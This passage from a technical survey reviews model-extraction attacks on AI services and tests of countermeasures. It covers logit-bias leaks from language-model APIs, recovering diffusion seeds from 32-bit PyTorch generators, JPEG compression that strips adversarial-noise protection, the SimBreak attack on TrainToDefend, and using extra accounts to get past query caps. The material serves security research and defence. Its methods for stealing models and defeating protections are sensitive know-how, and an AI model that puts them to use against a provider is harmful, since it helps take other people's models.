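The two teams that found the logit-bias attack disagreed about whether providers should block it. Carlini and colleagues recommended defences, but Finlayson and colleagues argued in their 2024 paper that providers might do better to leave it alone, because it also lets outsiders check what a company is doing.

A customer could record the slice of output space that a model's outputs occupy and compare it later. If the outputs change but the slice doesn't, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. If the slice changes too, the last layer has changed. An auditor could also catch a company selling access to an open model whose licence forbids commercial use, unless the company had fine-tuned it slightly to avoid detection.

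Their case depends on the leak being of little use to thieves. They argue that a competitor who knows a model's width still cannot rebuild the last layer exactly or improve their own model. They concede that knowing the slice reduces the calls needed to collect each full output, by their estimate from 25,000 to about 800 for a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo. Full outputs help anyone who wants to train an imitation. They answer that imitation was already a known threat, which is true, but a thirtyfold reduction in calls still hurts the provider. Carlini and colleagues left open whether stealing a layer adds to the danger from ordinary imitation.

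An auditor could use such a leak even if it were not open to everyone. In 2025, Finlayson and colleagues proposed that providers give their ellipsoid to a trusted third party. If a customer sued over a harmful answer and the provider denied having produced it, the third party could check whether the log-probabilities lay on the ellipsoid. It would not need the rest of the model or the customer's prompt. However, someone could fake an answer by combining genuine outputs to different prompts. The scheme would also require the provider to return log-probabilities.

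Rankings may offer a better compromise. The 2026 paper by Finlayson and colleagues shows that the order of a model's most likely tokens also identifies it, and that no efficient algorithm can forge the full set of possible orders in every case unless P = NP, which is widely believed to be false. For Pythia 70M, the order of the top 370 tokens ruled out a sibling model about half the time, while an attacker needed about 16,000 tokens for a useful reconstruction. A service could publish rankings between those two lengths, and the team suggests using the hidden width as the limit. OpenAI's top 20 would be far too short to identify a model this way.

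Such a signature would help a company that suspected someone had leaked its weights. An investigator could collect a few rankings from the API and test whether the leaked file can produce them. The signature would not help against a thief who had trained a proxy, because the proxy would have different weights. Even one training step on Pythia, which changed no weight by more than 0.00012, altered the signature completely.

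### Datasets made with closed image editors

People already openly collect the outputs of closed image editors on a large scale. *GPT-IMAGE-EDIT-1.5M* (2025) is a public dataset of GPT-generated images for training image editors, with about 1.5 million examples. *TextSculptor* (2026), which deals with editing text in images, cites it along with Pico-Banana-400K, a smaller dataset from another closed editor. It also cites Echo-4o, which used images from OpenAI's GPT-4o to improve other image generators.

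These datasets are much larger than those in the extraction experiments. Hu and Pang used 50,000 images to copy a face generator, and the attacks in *Good Artists Copy, Great Artists Steal* used at most 80,000 queries to copy a filter. At the $0.016 per picture assumed in the filter study, 1.5 million pictures would cost about $24,000. The price of a current editor may be quite different, but a small company could afford roughly that much.

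As with the stolen filters, collecting these pictures requires no latent code. The datasets show that people can gather the material to train a proxy, but the size of a dataset doesn't establish whether a model trained on it matches the closed editor.

Counting these datasets as thefts would also be wrong. Their makers published what they had done, and Microsoft's research programme supplied computing for GPT-Image-Edit-1.5M. Microsoft's support does not show that OpenAI agreed to the use of its images. Whether a use is permitted depends on the service's terms and the purpose of the new model. Carlini and colleagues' experiment was more clearly permitted, because OpenAI approved it in advance and checked the results afterwards.

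### Thefts that nobody reports

Almost all public reports of model extraction come from researchers who wanted to publish. A commercial thief has good reason to keep quiet, and a distribution copy made from 50,000 purchased pictures may carry no obvious trace of its source. The purchases might also go unnoticed, especially if the thief spread them over several accounts. The absence of known thefts from image services is therefore weak evidence that none have happened.

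Two research teams found the logit-bias attack at about the same time, and Carlini and colleagues concluded that malicious attackers would probably have found it too. Anyone who did so before March 2024 could have extracted the last layer of ada for a few dollars, and neither OpenAI nor the public would necessarily know.

Observing services that never exposed a latent code cannot establish whether withholding it prevents theft. If nobody has stolen their generators, withholding the code may have protected them, or nobody may have tried. A fair comparison would need similar services with and without readable codes, and a reliable count of thefts from each, which companies have little incentive to publish. Controlled tests, in which researchers attack the same model with and without a particular defence, avoid this problem.

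## Tests of countermeasures, from withholding the code to watermarking

A service has to give its users images, but it can usually withhold the latent codes. None of the experiments described so far tested attacks on the same generator both with and without readable codes, so the benefit of withholding them has to be inferred from what each attack needed. Researchers have tested other countermeasures directly, mostly on small models, and several fail once the attacker adapts.

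### A handle instead of a code

To withhold the code, the server could draw a code $z$ when a user asks for a new face, generate the picture, store $z$ under a random label (the handle), and return only the picture and the handle. To make the face older, the user sends back the handle with "age +2", and the server computes $z+\alpha n$ and returns the new picture. The sliders have a fixed range and a modest number of positions, and the server always measures them from the original code. Otherwise a user could repeatedly save an edited face as a new one and push the same slider again, moving well past its range.

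The handle must reveal nothing about the code. If it were a sequential number that also served as the random seed, anyone who knew the random number routine could recompute the code. The server could also encrypt the code with its own key and use the result as the handle. It would then keep no database of codes, and the vec2vec attack starts from such a database.

This design should stop exact weight recovery, because the attacker can no longer change inputs in tiny steps. Ten sliders with 21 positions each still give about 17 trillion versions of one face, but the positions are much too far apart for finding kinks. The design should also prevent a mapping copy of a GAN, since an attacker who can't see the codes can't tell the code space from a rotated version of it. Hijack-GAN would fail too, because it has to send its edited codes to the target.

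Even if the provider withholds the latent codes, an attacker can still copy the model's output distribution, as Hu and Pang's attacker did after discarding the codes. An attacker can also still copy an edit from pictures taken before and after a slider is moved, or copy a whole filter by uploading photographs.

Honest users can still recreate a face when the service withholds the code. They would need the service even if they had the code, because a code is useless without the generator. The server can reproduce the picture exactly from its handle, as long as it keeps the old version of the model. But users can no longer search for their own edit directions, and researchers cannot check whether the service really used the same code twice.

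Blending two faces is harder to offer safely. The server could accept two handles and a mixing ratio, but this can reopen the access that withholding was meant to close. Put the hidden codes of many saved faces side by side in a matrix $Z$. A blend with weights $a$ then returns

$$G(Za).$$

If the service accepts any weights and the attacker has saved 512 faces with independent codes, the weights $a$ act as a code the attacker can set. The attacker doesn't know $Z$, but can treat it as part of the generator's first layer and copy the function from weights to pictures. In the three-pixel generator, suppose two saved faces have hidden codes $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ and pictures $(2,1,2)$ and $(2,-1,0)$. An equal blend gives $(2,0,1)$. The attacker doesn't know that this picture has the code $(1,0)$, but can predict every other blend from the first two pictures.

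Limiting each blend to two faces doesn't help if users can save the result and blend it again. A cautious service would refuse to blend an image that is already a blend and offer only a few mixing ratios.

### Recovering a hidden code by inversion

An attacker might try to recover a picture's code by inversion, but inversion needs a generator, and the attacker doesn't have the target. They could take a public generator trained on similar faces and search for the code that makes it produce the same picture, but that would be a code for the public generator. If the two generators were trained separately, their codes have no known relation to each other. The method looks more promising when the company fine-tuned its model from the public one, because the two may still respond to codes in much the same way. It is not known how much fine-tuning would make the method fail.

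One paper, *Prompt Pirates Need a Map* (Mächtle, Shetty and colleagues, 2025), measures how close an attacker can get to a diffusion model's starting noise. Unrelated noise had a mean squared distance of 2.00 from the true noise, and an optimiser reduced this to 1.00. A block of zeros would do about as well, because the squares of standard Gaussian numbers average 1. As the paper describes it, the optimiser's loss compares the candidate noise with the compressed final picture without running the diffusion model, so the result is weak evidence of how well a proper inversion would work. With a flow model, an attacker who had a close public relative of the target could try following the velocity field backwards from picture to noise, but the paper did not test this.

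### Guessing the seed

Guessing the seed worked far better than optimising. Many image generators run on PyTorch, a software library whose default random number routine for CPUs uses only the lowest 32 bits of a seed. This leaves only $2^{32}$, or about 4.3 billion, possible blocks of starting noise, however long the seed is. Mächtle and colleagues found this weakness in several popular tools, including ComfyUI and InvokeAI, though in some others it affected only certain versions or configurations. The reference code for Stable Diffusion 3.5, an open text-to-image model, drew its seeds from an even smaller range of 100,000.

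Their program, SeedSnitch, encodes the finished picture into its compressed form $z_0$, generates the noise $\epsilon_s$ for every seed $s$, and picks the seed with the smallest mean squared distance to $z_0$. With $n$ numbers in each block, this distance is

$$\frac1n\lVert z_0-\epsilon_s\rVert^2=\frac1n\lVert z_0\rVert^2+\frac1n\lVert \epsilon_s\rVert^2-\frac2n\,z_0\cdot\epsilon_s.$$

The first term is the same for every seed, and the second is always close to 1. The last term identifies the right seed, because a finished picture keeps a faint trace of the noise it started from.

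A rough calculation suggests that even a faint trace of the true noise would be enough to identify the seed. The correlation between a picture and the noise from a wrong seed is typically about $1/\sqrt n$ in size, where $n$ is the number of values compared. SeedSnitch's final comparison uses 32,768 values, which makes this 0.0055, and the highest correlation among 4.3 billion wrong seeds would be about 0.034. A correlation of 0.1 with the true noise would therefore stand out clearly.

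| Test | Pictures | Seeds compared | Correct | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New pictures from the Stable Diffusion 3.5 reference code | 1,000 | All 100,000 | 100% | 85 seconds |
| Pictures from CivitAI, a sharing website | 895 | The right one and 100,000 decoys | 95% | Not given |
| CivitAI pictures known to use CPU noise | 50 | All 4.3 billion | 100% | 140 minutes |

The paper's summary combines the last two rows to report that about 95% of the seeds can be found in 140 minutes each. The researchers ran the full search on only 50 pictures, which the previous test had already shown to have CPU noise. It worked on all 50, using ordinary JPEG files that anyone could download.

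The attacker must know the model's encoder, its settings and its random number routine, which is easy for an open model. A company that privately fine-tuned an open model might also be exposed, because the search never runs the denoising network. If the company kept the public encoder and a known routine, an attacker could recover the noise behind its pictures without its weights. An attacker with access only to outputs would then have code-image pairs. The fine-tuned case is an inference, since Mächtle and colleagues attacked only pictures from openly available models.

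To collect enough pairs to train a copy, an attacker could generate the noise for each seed once and compare it with all 50,000 pictures. This would take far less computing than 50,000 separate searches, which at 140 minutes each would occupy the two processors for 13 years.

The same search doesn't work on a GAN. It relies on the starting noise having the same layout as the compressed picture, so that the two can be compared number by number. A GAN's 512-number code has no such layout, so testing a guessed code would require the generator itself.

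Mächtle and colleagues used the seeds to steal prompts, which people sell. Their second program, PromptPirate, holds the seed fixed and tries combinations of style phrases such as "cinematic lighting", keeping and recombining those that bring the output closest to the target picture. It takes about an hour per picture. When the subject was known, its prompts produced pictures with a perceptual similarity of 0.52 to the originals, compared with 0.47 for the best earlier method. The researchers call the seed essential, but PromptPirate's scores fell by only 5% on average when they gave it a wrong one.

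The proposed fix is ChaCha20, a cryptographic random number routine, with 256-bit seeds. Generating the noise takes about eight times as long, but this step accounts for at most 0.037% of the total time, so users would not notice. Even a true 64-bit seed would lengthen the 140-minute search to more than a million years. PyTorch's security extension doesn't solve the problem because one of its modes does not accept seeds and the other still uses 32 bits.

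A long seed protects a picture only if the seed is hard to guess. Some CivitAI users had chosen small numbers as seeds, and an attacker would try those first whatever the routine. A service that withholds codes should therefore draw the seeds itself. The fix also doesn't protect pictures that are already public. When the paper appeared, Hugging Face had acknowledged the problem in its Diffusers library but planned no immediate change, Easy Diffusion was discussing it, and the other projects had not replied.

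### Changing the codes behind the user's back

A service can also leave the codes exposed but secretly replace the ones users submit. Hu and Pang tested two versions of this idea on their Progressive GAN face generator, along with four ways of altering the generated pictures.

In linear interpolation, the service takes two of the codes a user has sent and returns pictures for nine points on the line between them. It repeats this with other pairs until it has returned as many pictures as the user asked for. A thief who requests 50,000 faces gets about 5,556 sequences of nine similar faces.

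Semantic interpolation uses the InterFaceGAN method. For each code, the service returns 12 edited versions of the same face, with changes such as baldness, eyeglasses or a moustache, so the 50,000 pictures show only about 4,167 different people.

| Defence | Setting | Protection as queries rise from 10,000 to 90,000 | Image-quality score (no defence: 42.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear interpolation | Nine points between two codes | Fades | 42.6 |
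| Semantic interpolation | 12 edits of each face | Steady | 40.0 |
| Gaussian noise | Variance 0.001 | Steady | 23.6 |
| Adversarial noise | A classifier mistakes each face for a goldfish | Fades | 37.9 |
| Gaussian blur | Width 0.4 | Fades | 47.8 |
| JPEG compression | Quality 85 | Fades | 36.0 |

All six defences increased the distance between the copy's pictures and the target's training data, which is the measure of protection here. They did much less against a thief who only wants to match the target. Under these defences, the copies still got closer to the target with more queries, and Hu and Pang concluded that owners can do little about this except limit queries.

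They suggest that interpolation works because the returned faces resemble one another and because the altered codes no longer follow the prior. For this generator, the similarity of the faces is the more likely cause. Departing from the prior probably matters little, since uniform codes also depart from it and gave slightly better copies than Gaussian ones.

Semantic interpolation protects the distribution by returning many edits of each face, but those edits are the training data a thief needs to copy the editing function. The paper does not discuss this drawback. A company that mainly sells an editing tool would be giving away the more valuable of the two.

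The evidence that these defences preserve image quality is also weak. Lower scores in the table's last column mean better images, so by that measure adding noise made the faces much better, which seems unlikely. A second automatic score was 18.87 for all six defences and for no defence, which suggests that it wasn't sensitive to the changes. The example pictures in the paper look fine, but they are only 64×64 pixels.

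In all of these tests, the attacker trains on the pictures without cleaning them up first. Hu and Pang admit that an attacker might remove the Gaussian noise, their most effective defence. Noise of this kind should protect even less against an attacker who trains on code-image pairs, because fresh random noise averages out in the regression.

### Adversarial noise and a simple answer to it

Queyrut and colleagues tested noise that doesn't average out. The service runs each picture $x$ through a public classifier and moves every pixel a small step $\epsilon$ in the direction that increases the classifier's loss $L$:

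$$x'=x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x L(x)\bigr).$$

This is the fast gradient sign method, a standard way to fool classifiers. It also disrupts the training of the thief's generator, which is trained to reproduce the altered pictures. The paper's text gives the step size as 0.01, but the values next to the results are 0.1 for digits and 0.03 for clothing.

In response, the thief saves every picture as a JPEG before training on it. The compression discards fine detail, including some of the noise. The table gives the FID between the copy's images and the real training images for a thief with one account.

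| Data | Queries | No defence | Adversarial noise | Adversarial noise, thief uses JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 100 | 184.0 | 182.0 | 188.9 |
| | 500 | 133.7 | 143.5 | 141.0 |
| | 3,000 | 53.7 | 68.3 | Not tested |
| Clothing | 100 | 96.2 | 167.5 | 97.0 |
| | 500 | 86.3 | 135.2 | 90.5 |
| | 3,000 | 61.2 | 91.5 | Not tested |

Across all budgets and numbers of accounts, the noise raised the copy's FID by an average of 19.6 on digits and 48 on clothing. The FID of the service's own pictures rose by only 2.7 on digits and 5.0 on clothing. But on clothing, the effect on the copy shrank as the thief collected more pictures, from about 70 points at 100 queries per account to about 30 at 3,000.

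JPEG compression removed most of the protection that noise provided on clothing images. In the settings where Queyrut and colleagues tested compression, the noise alone raised the FID by an average of 62.6, but after compression the increase was only 3.3. On digits, the average increase fell from 14.1 to 9.1. These tests stopped at 500 queries per account, and FID does not measure how well each copy reproduces the picture for a given code.

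Hu and Pang used JPEG compression as a defence, but here it helps the attacker. Compression removes fine detail from every picture, both the detail produced by the model and the detail added by the protection, so its effect depends on which matters more for the copy.

### Defences against exact recovery

Exact weight recovery depends on precise outputs, so rounding them is an obvious countermeasure. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) tested this on a classifier's confidence scores. Rounding to two or three decimal places weakened attacks that solve equations for the weights, but the attacker still did far better than with class labels alone. Rounding to three or four places severely undermined the attack on some decision trees and had no effect on others.

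The same trade-off applies to modern attacks. Suppose a service rounds its outputs to the nearest 0.001. An attacker who estimates a slope from two queries a distance $h$ apart can be wrong by up to $0.001/h$. At $h=0.00001$ the error can reach 100, which makes the estimate useless. At $h=0.1$ it is at most 0.01, provided there is no kink between the two queries. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* that a 2026 MIT course report by Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja used longer intervals to recover models despite rounding. In a generator with thousands of neurons, kinks lie close together, so there may be no long intervals without one.

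Wu and colleagues' own target is TrainToDefend, which Kurian and Aysu proposed in 2025 as the first defence designed against exact recovery. It changes how the owner trains the network. The training loss includes an extra term,

$$\lambda\sum_{(i,j)}\lVert W_i-W_j\rVert^2,$$

that pulls the weight vectors $W_i$ and $W_j$ of chosen pairs of neurons towards each other. The idea was that similar neurons would switch on and off together, so that the attacker would measure a mixture of their weights. Protecting the first layer should be enough, since the attacks need it to reach the second. Kurian and Aysu reported that existing attacks failed to extract the protected networks within 48 hours.

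Wu and colleagues found that the defence worked for a different reason. In six protected networks, they counted how often a small step around a kink switched more than one first-layer neuron. For steps of up to about 0.00003, this never happened. At 0.0001, it happened 15 times in 301,632 attempts on one network and not at all on the others. Similar neurons therefore still switch separately, and the attacker can measure each one without interference from the others.

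The attack failed at the next stage, where it sorts measurements by neuron. The old program treated two measured weight vectors as belonging to the same neuron if enough of their entries agreed after rescaling. For networks with 784 inputs, ten matching entries were enough, even if the other 774 were quite different. One wrong match also merged two whole groups, and in the protected networks all the first-layer neurons ended up in a single group.

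Their replacement, SimBreak, compares all the entries at once. Take two neurons with weights $p=(1,2,3,4,5)$ and $q=(1,2,3,4,9)$. Four of the five entries agree, which would satisfy the old rule at this size. SimBreak looks for the factor that brings $q$ closest to $p$,

$$\lambda^*=\frac{p\cdot q}{\lVert q\rVert^2}=\frac{75}{111}\approx0.68,$$

and measures the difference that remains. Here it is 28% of the length of $p$, far more than measurement error would explain, so these are two neurons. SimBreak also checks that the biases agree under the same factor.

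With this change alone, recovery of the first layer's weights and biases, up to scale and sign, rose from 0% to 100% on all six networks, with a largest relative error of about $2\times10^{-7}$. The networks classify digits and have 8 to 64 neurons per layer. Wu and colleagues did not extract a complete network, and for the deeper ones the usual difficulties with later layers would remain. But the defence did not protect the first layer, as it was supposed to, and owners would have had to retrain their models to use it.

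### Encoders that have to return codes

A company that sells features can't withhold its codes, so it has to make them less useful to a thief. B4B does this by adding more noise to an account's codes as its queries cover more of the encoder's output space. A thief's queries cover much more of that space than an ordinary customer's. For example, a customer who classifies traffic signs stays in one small region. The service measures coverage by dividing the space into buckets and counting how many each account has reached. It also transforms the codes differently for each account, so that several accounts cannot simply pool their answers.

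This approach would be hard to apply to a face generator, because an honest user who presses a button for random faces covers the latent space as widely as a thief does. It may suit a photo editor's encoder better, since most people upload pictures of the same few friends.

The separate transformations are easier to carry over. With a Gaussian prior, a service could show each account its codes in a different secret rotation. Users could still save, blend and edit their codes. A thief with one account would gain almost as much as before, because a copy that works with rotated codes produces the same faces. But a thief with ten accounts would have incompatible sets of pairs, and would have to work out the rotations before combining them.

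### Query caps and detection

Hu and Pang consider query caps the only effective defence against a thief who just wants to match the target's output. A cap per account only slows a thief down, though, and under the free-account limits in the *CLUES* survey, anyone with a few dozen accounts could get 50,000 pictures. A cap low enough to stop a thief would also annoy honest customers who use the service heavily.

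Attacks that recover exact weights can take hundreds of millions of queries even on small networks, so any ordinary query cap would stop them. Their queries also look unusual, because the attacker sends long runs of codes that lie on a straight line or differ only in the sixth decimal place, which no one editing a face would do. Hu and Pang mention PRADA, an earlier method that detects abnormal query patterns sent to classifiers. A similar detector could probably catch exact recovery on a service with writable codes.

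This countermeasure would not catch an attacker who wants a distribution copy or one who collects random pairs. Both send codes drawn from the prior or let the service draw them, as honest users do, so the service can identify them only by the number of requests they make.

### Making pictures bad to learn from

For text-to-image services, *Safeguarding Text-to-Image Generative Models Against Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation* proposes a newer form of adversarial noise, WaveGuard. A separate network takes each finished picture $x$ and adds a change $\delta$, with no pixel moving by more than a chosen limit. The authors trained it to make

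$$\lVert E(x+\delta)-E(m)\rVert^2$$

small, where $E$ is Stable Diffusion's encoder and $m$ is a fixed black-and-white pattern. To a person, the protected picture looks almost unchanged. To a latent diffusion model with this encoder, it looks more like the pattern, so a thief who fine-tunes such a model learns the wrong thing.

The design accounts for attempts to defeat it with JPEG compression. Training includes compressing and blurring the pictures, so the network learns changes that survive both. It also needs only one pass per picture, whereas many earlier methods run a slow search for each one.

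The tests use the styles of 28 painters. The service is a version of Stable Diffusion adapted to their work, and the thief fine-tunes a public model on the service's pictures. The paper reports a favourable balance between protection, picture quality and speed. Protecting a style is a narrower goal than stopping a thief from copying the model's distribution, because the thief here already has a capable public model and only wants the style. The noise is also designed against one particular encoder, so it might not protect against a thief who uses a model with a different encoder or a GAN that learns directly from pixels.

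### Proving that a model is a copy

A watermark is meant to let the owner recognise a stolen model afterwards, perhaps in court, not to prevent the theft. A defence can be useful if it makes copies somewhat worse, but to serve as proof, a watermark has to reliably distinguish a copy from a model that someone trained honestly on similar data.

Queyrut and colleagues tried to watermark the stolen generator through its training data. They trained one network to hide a 100-bit fingerprint in every picture the service returned and another to read it. If the stolen generator learned to reproduce the fingerprint along with the pictures, the owner could read it from its output.

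The fingerprint failed. In 135 thefts, the reader never got more than 60% of the bits right, when guessing gives 50%. That difference means little, because a reader that returned the same random answer for every picture would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time. Queyrut and colleagues suggest that the fingerprint failed because their attacks train the copy by matching pixels, while the method assumes ordinary GAN training. If so, it might still work against an attack like Hu and Pang's, which trains a GAN on the stolen pictures, but this is untested. Watermarks also failed in *Good Artists Copy, Great Artists Steal*, the study of stolen image filters.

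Hu and Pang left ownership tests for future work in 2021, but their measurements suggest a possible test. One of their copies had an FID of 1.02 from its target and 4.93 from the real faces. If a suspect model's pictures are that much closer to the owner's pictures than to any real photographs, the model was probably trained on the owner's pictures. The owner would also need to show that generators trained without those pictures do not come equally close, because two models with the same architecture and training photographs may share many mistakes.

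A mapping copy is much easier to prove. The owner picks a few secret codes, sends them to the suspect's service and checks whether the same faces come back. An independently trained GAN would have practically no chance of passing. The test requires the suspect's service to accept codes, so a thief can hide the evidence by withholding the code too and offering only named sliders.

To identify stolen weights, an owner could train the generator to return a logo for one secret code. An investigator with access to the stolen file could then enter that code and get the logo. A copy trained on random pairs of codes and outputs would not have learned the logo, because none of the thief's codes would be near the secret one.

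### Countermeasures by attack goal

In the table, "tested" means that someone ran the experiment, sometimes only on classifiers or encoders. "Inferred" means that the answer follows from how the attack works.

| Countermeasure | Parameter recovery | Mapping copy | Distribution copy | Proxy for an attribute, edit or encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding the code | Inferred: blocks it | Inferred: blocks it for GANs, perhaps not for diffusion models | Tested: no protection, since the attack works without codes | Tested: no protection for filters. Inferred: blocks Hijack-GAN and encoder theft |
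| Long, secret seeds | Inferred: no further effect | Inferred: stop the recovery of noise from pictures | Inferred: no effect | Inferred: no effect |
| Interpolated codes | Inferred: block it | Inferred: block it | Tested: worse match to the training data | Inferred: the semantic version helps the thief |
| Random noise, blur or JPEG on pictures | Inferred: hinder it | Unknown | Tested: worse match to the training data, mostly fading with more queries | Unknown |
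| Adversarial noise | Inferred: hinders it | Unknown, since the tests measured only FID | Tested: worse copies, but JPEG undoes part or most of the effect | Unknown |
| WaveGuard | Unknown | Unknown | Tested: for imitation of style only | Unknown |
| Rounded outputs | Tested on other models: weakens some attacks, but longer steps can get around it | Inferred: little effect | Inferred: little effect | Inferred: little effect |
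| TrainToDefend | Tested on small classifiers: broken in the protected layer | Inferred: no effect | Inferred: no effect | Inferred: no effect |
| Noise that grows with coverage (B4B) | Unknown | Unknown | Inferred: cannot separate thieves from users | Tested on feature encoders, unknown for photo editors |
| Query caps | Inferred: block it | Tested: fewer pairs give worse copies. Inferred: extra accounts get around the caps | Tested: fewer pictures give worse copies. Inferred: extra accounts get around the caps | Inferred: weak, since some attacks need only thousands of queries |
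| Fingerprints in pictures (proof only) | Inferred: absent from stolen weights | Tested: not readable in the copy | Unknown for copies trained as GANs | Tested: watermarks failed on filters |
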